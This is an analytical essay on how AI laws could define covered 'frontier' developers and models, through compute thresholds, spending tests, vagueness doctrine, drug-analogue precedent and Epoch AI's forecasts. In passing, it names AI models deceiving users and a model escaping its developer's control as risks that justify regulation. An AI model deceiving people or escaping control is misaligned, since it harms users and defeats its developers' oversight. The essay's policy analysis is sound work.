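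Under this rule, a model could leave the category while it was still the most capable in the world, because regulators had studied it thoroughly. The category could also include a weaker model with a strange new design. California's fixed number and the EU's comparison with the leading models would both still cover the top model.

The existing thresholds were partly meant to identify unfamiliar models. When President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 1047 adopted 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, according to the paper. A model at the threshold would have taken at least twice as much compute as anything regulators had seen. It was reasonable to expect surprises from such a model, but a fixed number doesn't change even though people have since studied larger models.

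A legislature could make the number move by tying it to what the regulator has already examined:

threshold = 2 × the training compute of the largest model the regulator has finished studying

With a starting point of 5 × 10^25 operations, this formula gives a threshold of 10^26. If the regulator then finishes work on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises to 6 × 10^26. If the regulator were slow, the threshold would stay low and the law would cover more models, so developers would have a reason to help the regulator finish. But the formula would miss Wren, because its developer used better methods and less compute.

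An inventory of models would also be much harder to run than one of chemicals. A chemist can usually identify a substance by its structure and look it up, and benzene made next year will be the same as benzene made today. But developers keep changing their models after release. The European Commission has found it hard to say which changes matter, and for now it treats every version that one developer makes from the same large pre-training run as the same model. Under that rule, a listing based on a January version would also cover a far more capable version released in June. Counting every update as a new model would leave regulators with more reviews than they could ever finish.

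It is also hard to know when to list a model, because regulators can't count the abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The paper concludes that a workable law would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator with the power to sort models through a set procedure. These options bring back numbers and official judgement, though the officials would at least be answering a different question.

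Familiar things can also be dangerous. The original chemicals inventory included tens of thousands of substances that companies were already making, and the government had never reviewed most of them for safety. One was asbestos, which doctors had long known killed people. If regulators know that a model is excellent at designing viruses, it should not escape regulation just because they understand it. A test of how well regulators understand a model can decide which models need investigation, but a government still needs separate rules for the dangers it finds.

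### Two sets of faults

A critic can object that combining the two methods keeps the faults of both. The number is still arbitrary, and developers below it can no longer rely on it. Officials still have to make difficult judgements, and now they must also check calculations. Heron's developer has to comply, argue its case and wait for a decision, and Wren's developer can't be sure that its model will stay outside the law.

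The usual argument for combining the two methods is that each handles the cases it is good at. Suppose there are 100 general-purpose models, and a perfectly informed regulator would cover 11 of them. Ten models are above the compute line, of which eight should be covered and two, like Heron, should not. Of the 90 models below the line, three, like Wren, should be covered. Using the compute line alone would misclassify five models. Officials who examined all 100 and judged 95% of them correctly would also misclassify five.

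The officials could instead examine only the ten models above the line and the ten most suspicious ones below it. At the same 95% accuracy, they would make one mistake on average, provided all three Wrens are among the suspicious ones. If two of the Wrens go unnoticed, the expected number of mistakes rises to three.

This example overstates the benefit of combining the two methods, because officials are most likely to misjudge the models that are hard to place. If they were right about only 80% of those 20 models, they would make four mistakes, almost as many as the number alone would make. And if the other 80 models were so easy that officials never misjudged them, examining all 100 would also produce four mistakes. The number would then save 80 examinations but would not improve accuracy. That saving would still be useful to a government that employs few people who can evaluate a frontier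 model.

The uncertainty also affects fewer companies than the objection implies. A company with a few hundred customers and a modest model trained with 10^23 operations has little reason to fear designation. A company whose cheap model matches the world's best has more reason to worry, but it probably knows its results are unusual, and its duties begin only after the Commission notifies it of the designation.

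Combining a compute threshold with official judgement also weakens the incentive to train just below the threshold. A developer that keeps its training run under 10^25 FLOP avoids having to notify the Commission, but the Commission could still designate the model if it proves highly capable. California has no equivalent power. The EU's advantage depends on whether developers believe the Commission would use this power, and it has not yet done so in a well-publicised case.

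## The case for covering developers instead of models

Most of the tests described so far measure the model, but a law could measure the developer instead. American law takes this approach to banks, treating one as "systemically important" once it has $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve then examines the bank more closely, without anyone first having to decide which of its loans are dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, uses this rule to illustrate how thresholds direct regulators' attention. It lists four things an AI threshold could measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself and its impact.

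Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier law should cover developers instead of models. By "entity-based" they mean that the law applies to a company because of facts about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper in July 2025.

### What a model threshold leaves out

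In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047. Such models also do better with more computing power per answer, so two companies could get quite different results from the same model. Training compute doesn't measure this, or the effect of the software that connects a model to tools.

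Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had already partly answered this argument that April. They pointed out that when models are given the same computing power at the time of use, those trained with more compute tend to perform better. They preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. This is a fair defence of compute as a first filter, but it doesn't address small models that perform as well as much larger ones.

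Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can keep the definition of training compute up to date. Legislators have to decide whether to count the computing used when one model writes training data for another, when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and when a model keeps learning after release. If states decide differently, a model could be covered in one state but not in its neighbour. A legal test based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

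The case for covering developers also rests on risks that come from a company's conduct rather than from the features of a particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have a skilled autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does know some. Regulators who assessed each model separately could miss the danger of letting the two work together.

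They compare this with drugs and banking. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does next, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. AI developers seem closer to banks, because they keep running and changing their models. Ball noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A model that anyone can download is less like a bank's product and more like a pill, because the developer can't control copies on other people's computers.

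The paper also considers regulating the uses of AI and finds this worse in some ways. A user usually can't detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. Rules on uses can also apply very broadly. Under a Texas bill from 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

### A trigger based on spending

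Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

A high spending threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models. Legislators who aren't AI specialists would find those changes easier to follow.

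The trigger doesn't settle what a covered company must do. The lightest rules would require it to publish information about its riskiest activities. The heaviest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power stations, with licences and continuous inspections. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions. The paper supports some form of transparency requirement but doesn't endorse any of these specific sets of rules.

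It does explain how disclosure could work without a definition of a "new" model. A company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. Whether the company called the result a new model or an update would make no legal difference.

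### How far the law has moved

Ball later turned the idea into a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would require safety frameworks from developers that spend at least $1 billion over 36 months, with no compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that also has no compute threshold and sets much lower dollar amounts.

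California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act take a more cautious approach. Both cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and how heavy a developer's duties are depends on its finances.

| Law or proposal | Financial test | Period | Needs a model above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion in AI spending | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one | No |
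| Ball's draft statute | At least $1 billion in AI spending | Previous 36 months | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $100 million in spending, and $5 million on any one model | Past year | No |
| SB 53, "large" | Over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Previous 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Previous 36 months | Yes |

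The 36-month period makes the spending test much easier to meet. A company that spends $350 million a year falls far short of $1 billion in any single year, but it reaches $1.05 billion in three years, enough for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier if its revenue is high enough.

The FRONTIER Act adds duties at each tier. On top of the basic transparency and incident reports, large developers must publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether their safety practices are good enough and reports at least every six months. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the audit to a professor quickly checking that a student has answered the question, and the verification to the slower work of judging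 the argument.

California's SB 53 has one upper tier, for large developers. Legislators added the tier's revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Among frontier developers, only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

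Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws that combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be "a sensible, intermediate step". But the compute condition in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leaves open the gap that worried them most. A company could spend $20 billion on dozens of efficient models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and have no duties under either text.

### A rich laboratory with little revenue

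Suppose a laboratory called Longshore raises $14 billion from investors. Over three years it spends $2 billion, $4 billion and then $6 billion on AI development, and earns $20 million from research contracts. It trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally, to speed up its own research.

Longshore is a frontier developer under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but its revenue keeps it in the lowest tier of each. Developers in that tier must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so Longshore doesn't have to publish one. It must report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to assess the risks of using the model internally or tell the government about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would have covered it from the first year.

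If Longshore then sells $60 million of subscriptions, it enters the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, even though its model hasn't changed. This makes some sense, because releasing a model gives more people a chance to misuse it. But a thief can steal a model, or the model can escape its developer's control, before it has any customers.

Safe Superintelligence is a real company with a similar balance sheet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it had no revenue, and FutureSearch still describes it as pre-revenue, with roughly 50 employees. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

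King calls the double test a loophole and proposes that passing either the revenue or the spending test should make a developer "very large". Longshore, which has spent $12 billion, would then move straight to the top tier. But if Congress changed only that tier, a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the bottom tier until it had spent $10 billion, then skip the middle tier. Safe Superintelligence would probably stay in the bottom tier, since it has raised less than $10 billion in total.

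King's either/or test would also make a supermarket chain with $6 billion in revenue "very large" if it trained a single model just above the compute threshold. AI spending alone looks like the better test for the upper tiers, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor even if it has sold nothing.

The FRONTIER Act's test would be hard to change once it became law. The U.S. House text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could bring Longshore into a higher tier. California could change its test sooner, through the yearly review of SB 53's definitions. One aim of the review, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is for "large frontier developer" to apply to "well-resourced" developers. Longshore is well resourced,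 so the state's technology department would have good reason to recommend a spending test.

### Defining the company and its spending

A law based on the developer doesn't have to define a new model, but it must define which companies count as part of the developer. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add in the finances of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Suppose a chip maker with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of Longshore's voting shares. Longshore stays in the bottom tier unless that stake amounts to control, in which case the two companies together pass both "very large" tests and Longshore moves to the top tier.

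The FRONTIER Act doesn't define control. Ball's draft sets the threshold at 25% of the voting interests, or less if the investor has a controlling influence in some other way. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control.

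Companies might also split their spending among several firms to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with such tricks. Courts can look past a sham company to its owners, and labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This answers deliberate evasion well, but it doesn't settle honest doubts about how to treat a large minority investor.

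Accountants would then have to decide what counts as AI spending. Suppose a company pays $1.2 billion for a data centre and uses 60% of it for research and the rest to serve customers. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable" to AI development, which probably means $720 million. Ball's draft counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so it might count the whole $1.2 billion. If research used only 45% of the data centre, the draft might count none of the money.

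Counting only *frontier* spending is also circular, because someone must first decide whether the money paid for frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample counts work meant to produce "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is at least as vague as most definitions of a frontier model. The vagueness matters less here, since a company that spends $8 billion a year will exceed the threshold on any reading, and only those near $1 billion will be in doubt. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by counting all AI development, including a car maker's work on self-driving, and relies on the compute condition to exclude companies that build nothing near the frontier.

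### Which models to test, and which developers escape

A large company may have hundreds of models, from a leading chatbot to a spam filter, and it can't test them all equally thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, so coverage again depends on the compute threshold. The developer can leave small models out of the framework even if they are very capable. Ball's draft instead lets the developer initially decide which models and training runs its framework covers. The developer must explain any exclusions, and outsiders can then challenge the explanation.

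Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that someone still has to detect and measure dangerous capabilities. They argue that this difficulty comes from the technology itself, while disputes over what counts as a new model come from a badly chosen legal category. Their approach does make some mistakes easier to correct, because a covered company that overlooks a dangerous small model in March still has to report on its models in June. A company that the law doesn't cover files no report in which to correct the mistake.

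A spending threshold provides no such second chance to cover a small developer. If a firm of 20 people spent $40 million adapting a publicly available model to virology, none of the financial tests in the table would cover the firm, however dangerous the resulting model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still need special rules, because new risks such as sophisticated deception are likely to appear there first. They admit they have no "very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work if only a few firms made such systems, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models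 for defence. That could limit the damage from the virology firm's model, but the firm would still have no duty to test it.

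## Can a developer know in advance that it is covered?

A company can check its plans against a numerical threshold, but it can't predict an official's judgement as reliably. Supporters of exact criteria think a company should never face penalties under a test it couldn't apply to itself. Supporters of recognition can reply that everyone is subject to loose legal standards, and that courts have let most of them stand.

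### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

The US Constitution does not let the government take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. American courts therefore refuse to enforce very unclear laws, which they call "void for vagueness." The doctrine aims to give people fair notice of what a law forbids before they act, and to limit arbitrary enforcement by giving police, prosecutors and judges a standard to follow.

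In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California loitering law mainly because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people whom police had stopped on suspicion to show "credible and reliable" identification. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years. Prosecutors charged him twice, and he was convicted once. The state's lawyers told the justices that, depending on the officer, a jogger without identification might only have to give a name and address or might have to answer questions about the route. The Court repeated an earlier statement that guidelines for enforcement are a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than notice.

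Businesses get less protection from vague laws, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). The Illinois village required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The fine for a first offence was up to $500. Flipside sold "roach clips", which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, and displayed pipes near a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine*. Its owner asked the village attorney which items the ordinance covered. The attorney advised him to clear a section of the store "for his protection", and the shop then sued.

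The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It said that economic rules can be vaguer because businesses have to plan carefully, so they can read the law before they act, and they can often ask officials what it means. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, which do less damage than criminal ones. The village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so the Court applied a stricter test. Flipside still lost because the ordinance clearly covered some of its stock. Nobody had defined "roach clip", but the justices thought that anyone in the trade could easily find out what it meant.

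The Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most useful of the three cases for AI because it concerned a law that required judges to assess risk. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon, an offence normally punishable by up to ten years in prison. With three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", the minimum sentence became 15 years. The definition of that term included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that otherwise involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The government argued that possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was such a crime.

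Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing an offence and then decide whether that version was risky enough. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, concluded that these two uncertainties together made the clause too vague. The listed crimes didn't help, because they differ so much in how dangerous they are. He compared the clause to the phrase "shades of red", which is clear by itself but confusing at the end of a list that includes navy blue.

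The Court had already decided four cases about the clause without finding a workable test. It also rejected the argument that a vague law is valid if it clearly covers some conduct. It had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously have broken it.

Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the distinctions in *Hoffman Estates* "blunt categorizations", and large AI fines show why. A civil penalty of $1 million a day could hurt a company far more than a small criminal fine. Courts don't always apply a lenient test to civil laws either. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court applied *Johnson*'s reasoning to a clause in immigration law, although deportation is a civil matter.

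### Legal certainty in the EU

EU courts deal with the same problem through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee their effects. The courts accept fairly loose wording. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge by shipping organisations to a directive that punished pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence". The judges thought the phrase clear enough because national legal systems already used the concept, but "frontier model" has no comparable legal history.

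Courts are much stricter about secrecy. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave an aircraft because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The list of prohibited items was in an annex that the EU had not published. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on passengers. A secret capability threshold that imposed duties on developers would presumably fail for the same reason.

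The EU AI Act mostly avoids both problems, because its compute threshold is public and the Commission has to tell a developer when it designates a model below that threshold.

### Drugs that resemble illegal drugs

The closest American precedent for a rule based on resemblance comes from drug law. In the 1980s, underground chemists got around the official list of illegal drugs by slightly altering the drugs' molecules. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act. The law treats a substance as though it were on the list if it is intended for human consumption and counts as an "analogue" of a seriously restricted drug.

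The definition has three parts:

1. The substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug.
2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to a listed drug's, or greater.
3. The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Congress joined these parts with "or", which would make the law very broad. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock of the federal court in Colorado pointed out that strong enough doses of caffeine would meet the second part, and powdered sugar would meet the third if someone sold it as cocaine. He therefore required a similar structure plus either a similar effect or a claim of one.

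The defendants in that case had sold AET, a drug that Upjohn had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and later withdrawn because of side effects. Anyone could still buy it from chemical suppliers. One chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that its structure was substantially similar to those of two listed hallucinogens because all three belong to the same chemical family. Another DEA chemist looked at a different part of the molecule and disagreed. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge one of the defendants because of this disagreement, and he had seen the report. Babcock dismissed the case, finding that scientists could not agree even on a method for judging similarity.

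Other courts have mostly upheld the act. In *United States v. Klecker*, which involved a hallucinogen called Foxy, the court rejected the defendant's argument that the definition was too vague, both in general and for that drug. Some of the decisions involved easier comparisons, such as between a listed drug and a solvent that the body turns into it.

The dispute over XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid, was harder. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie sold it in products known as "spice", and prosecutors compared it with a listed drug, JWH-018. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024), their lawyers' request for Supreme Court review, describes the trial. The prosecution's chemist used his own criteria for similarity and accepted that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. A defence chemist testified that most scientists thought the structures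 were not substantially similar, and a former DEA chemist agreed. The judge told jurors to give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning.

The jury convicted both men, and they received 20-year sentences for running a continuing criminal enterprise. Yet a Texas jury acquitted a retailer of analogue offences for selling the same products. Felman and colleagues add that the government doesn't publish a list of the substances it considers analogues. They were writing for the defence, but the different verdicts are hard to dismiss completely, even though the retailer may have known less. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless rejected the argument that the definition was too vague as applied to XLR-11 in *USA v. Galecki* (2023).

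### What the seller has to know

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the problem by deciding what a seller must know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but his labels said they were not for human consumption and contained no listed drugs or analogues. The trial judge had told the jury that McFadden needed to know he was selling a substance with certain effects and to intend people to consume it, but the Supreme Court held that a conviction required more.

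Prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge by showing that the seller knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even if the seller didn't know what it was. They can also prove it by showing that the seller knew the features that made the substance an analogue, even if the seller had never heard of the Analogue Act.

McFadden argued that the act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Supreme Court adopted his more demanding reading. The Court replied that the text was clear, and that a knowledge requirement in any case reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. The Court answered this side argument only briefly, so later challenges over particular drugs remained possible.

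The reply is convincing when a seller knows that a drug is illegal, because that seller has been warned. It is weaker when the prosecution relies on the drug's features, because a seller can know a drug's exact chemical structure and still not know whether a jury will call it "substantially similar" to another. Chief Justice John Roberts raised a related problem by asking readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance (hydrocodone is). He thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough without knowing that the law controls it.

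*McFadden* also undermines part of the reasoning in *Forbes*, because Babcock had relied partly on the absence of a knowledge requirement and the Supreme Court later supplied one. But that requirement does not settle the disagreement between the DEA's chemists.

### Models "similar to" named models

Suppose Congress required safety tests for any model "substantially similar" to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Knowledge would often be easier to prove than in a drug case, because developers compare their models with rivals' models and advertise the results. A company that announced it had matched GPT-5.5 could hardly claim surprise when the law applied. A company that avoided making the comparison might still be treated as knowing. In the XLR-11 case, the Ninth Circuit approved a jury instruction on "deliberate ignorance", which lets jurors treat a defendant who carefully avoids learning a fact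 as knowing it.

A test of structure doesn't transfer nearly as well to AI models. In drug law, requiring a similar structure keeps coffee from being covered. But many language models, from small ones that run on a phone to the leading ones, share the same basic design, so a structural test would exclude very little. It might also miss a new design that performs just as well. Drafters would have to rely mainly on what a model can do, and Babcock thought that kind of test too broad for drugs when used alone.

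Performance is at least easier to compare than molecular structure. Two laboratories can give two models the same tasks, whereas the chemists in *Forbes* had no agreed procedure. A developer could check its model before release if the law named the tests and covered models that scored within five points of GPT-5.5, but that would be an exact criterion. If the law left the tests open, a trial could easily become an argument between experts about which benchmarks matter.

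Naming several models as examples could add to the uncertainty, as listing examples did in *Johnson*. A developer whose model matched one example only in biology and another only in programming would not know whether the model was similar enough to either. Drafters could avoid this by naming the relevant ability as well as the model.

### Three possible rules

The doctrine treats three kinds of frontier law very differently.

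A statute might make it a crime to release a "frontier model" without testing it, but not define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that the scope of such a law would be "unacceptably uncertain". Prosecutors could answer that "frontier model" is a trade term, like "roach clip", and that the jury would be judging a real model, whereas the law in *Johnson* required courts to judge an imagined case.

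A law that covers models "at the frontier" without exact criteria might be enforceable against the developer of the world's best model, because courts don't usually let people complain that a law is vague for others when it plainly covers their own conduct. It would be hard to enforce against the developer of the tenth-best model, which would have to guess which abilities count and how close to the best a model must be to be covered. A court that followed *Johnson* closely might strike down the whole statute. Requiring proof that the developer knew its model was at the frontier would help only if people in the field agreed on what "at the frontier" meant.

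A statute might list compute, test results, autonomy and number of users, tell an agency to weigh them, and punish violations with civil fines. It would probably survive a challenge to the statute as a whole, especially if companies could ask the agency whether their own models were covered. Judges might look more closely if the fines were very large or the law included a power to shut down a business.

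A rule can survive a court challenge and still be hard to follow. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They say this in passing and offer no evidence of how much innovation would suffer. But an unweighted list of criteria, like the one in the EU act's Annex XIII, does leave developers guessing, so it would poorly serve California's aim of letting them know before training whether the law will cover them.

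The threshold under Executive Order 14409 is secret, but the doctrine largely does not apply because the scheme is voluntary. A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order and faces no penalty, so it loses no liberty or property that a court could protect.

The developer may still be very unsure what to do, because it can find out whether its model qualifies only by telling the government about an unreleased product. It also can't be sure that it can say no without consequences, particularly after the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models. It probably has no constitutional case unless officials use the secret threshold to impose a fine or refuse a licence. It could then argue that it had no chance to learn the rule.

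### Giving notice without a definition

Even if a government can't define a frontier model exactly, it can give developers fair warning, most simply by letting them ask whether the law covers their model. American taxpayers can request a private ruling from the Internal Revenue Service on a transaction they are planning, and Flipside could have petitioned the village for an interpretation of its ordinance. An AI regulator could answer within, say, 30 days and promise not to penalise a developer that relied on the answer. Publishing its reasons without the company's name would also help other developers.

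An advance ruling is only as reliable as the facts it is based on, and a developer that asks for one before training may not know what its model will be able to do. The regulator would have to give a conditional answer, for example by promising that the law won't apply unless the finished model passes a named hacking test. This gives the developer most, but not all, of the certainty it needs.

A second remedy is to start the duties only after designation, as the EU does for models below its compute threshold, so that a developer can't break them unknowingly. Developers would have notice, but officials could still enforce the law arbitrarily by designating one company's model and ignoring a rival's equally capable one. Requiring officials to give reasons for each decision would make that easier to spot.

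Published lists let everyone see which models the law covers, and a delay before a rule takes effect gives developers time to comply. American agencies normally have to wait at least 30 to 60 days after publishing a final rule before it takes effect, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They can skip the wait for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

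### The price of waiting

"Spice" shows how advance notice can help sellers avoid a ban. The DEA announced in November 2010 that it planned to list JWH-018, and the listing took effect on 1 March 2011. By then, according to Felman and colleagues, sellers had switched to a compound called AM-2201. When Congress listed that one in July 2012, the industry had already begun moving to XLR-11, which the DEA didn't list until May 2013. If the government had relied on lists alone, sellers could have kept switching to unlisted compounds for more than two years. The Analogue Act closed that gap by covering compounds similar to listed ones, but sellers had to guess whether a jury would find a compound similar enough.

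AI developers are less likely to evade a list of models this way, because most want to sell one good product for as long as possible. But new models arrive every few weeks, so a regulator that needs three months to designate one could always be a generation behind.

The cost of that delay depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose an unregulated model has a 4% chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar disaster, and that regulation would remove the risk. A delay of 97 days, the time the DEA took over JWH-018, would then cost about

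0.04 × (97 ÷ 365) × $1 billion ≈ $10.6 million

in expected damage. On these invented figures, it would be worth imposing duties such as testing and incident reports at once, even on some models that turned out to be harmless. It would be harder to justify suspending a product that earned hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period.

A government could therefore start the lighter duties on the day it notifies the developer, and give the developer a few weeks to object before the heavier duties begin. It could also require the developer to hand over existing test results and report incidents from before the designation. That would recover some of the lost information without punishing the developer for failing to foresee the designation.

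None of this helps much with a dangerous model that anyone can download, because a designation three months after release can't recall the copies people already have. For those models, the regulator would need to decide on coverage before release, when it knows less about what people will be able to do with them.

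## Does a fixed number keep picking out the right models?

A published number lets developers know whether the law covers their models, but it stays the same while chips and training methods improve. A threshold that separated the leading models from the rest in 2023 may not do so in 2027. More ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper, and at the same time companies can use better training methods to build very capable models without reaching it.

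### Counting the models above the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from a research group that tracks AI trends, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and 22 more that might have. Only two of the 33 had a numerical estimate above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

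A count for the end of 2026 would be partly guesswork, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. When Epoch lacks the details, it often infers a model's compute from the model's test scores. It tried this on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the estimate for a model that used 5 × 10^25 operations above 10^26.

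Epoch's forecast works in four steps:

1. Estimate the largest training run in each future year from the money companies invest, what a dollar of hardware can do and how long the run lasts. On past trends, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Work out how other models compare with the largest, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024. A few come close and most use far less.
3. Project the number of notable models a year, which has grown by about 18% annually. A model is notable if it is, for example, state of the art, widely used or highly cited.
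4. Draw that many models at random from the projected distribution and count those above the line.

Epoch ran this for past trends and for two plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

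These figures leave out models known only to their developers. They also count a base model and everything its developer builds on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from V3, are a single entry. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

In the median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use at least a tenth as much training compute as that year's largest training run. A threshold that rose with the largest run would therefore cover about a dozen new models a year, while the fixed threshold would have covered more than 200 in total by then. That total would be manageable if the law only required companies to publish short transparency reports, but a government could not closely examine 200 models with its current staff.

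### The same capability for less

Now suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A developer that wants to match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years earlier needs

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

At $2 per hour for each H100 chip, the rental bill falls from about $112 million to $14 million. If the rental price also halves, the bill falls to $7 million. After about three years and four months, the new model would be below the EU's threshold as well as California's.

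The pace is uncertain. If nine months of progress is worth a doubling of compute, as in the estimate quoted earlier, the result after three years is 6.25 × 10^24. If each halving took 16 months, it would be about 2.1 × 10^25. All three results are far below 10^26, so the direction hardly depends on the pace.

Two models from 2025 show how large the gap can be. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI gives Grok-3 138.7 points. A model that Alibaba released that July, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, has 145.3. It uses 22 billion parameters at a time, and Alibaba has said that it pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens:

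6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

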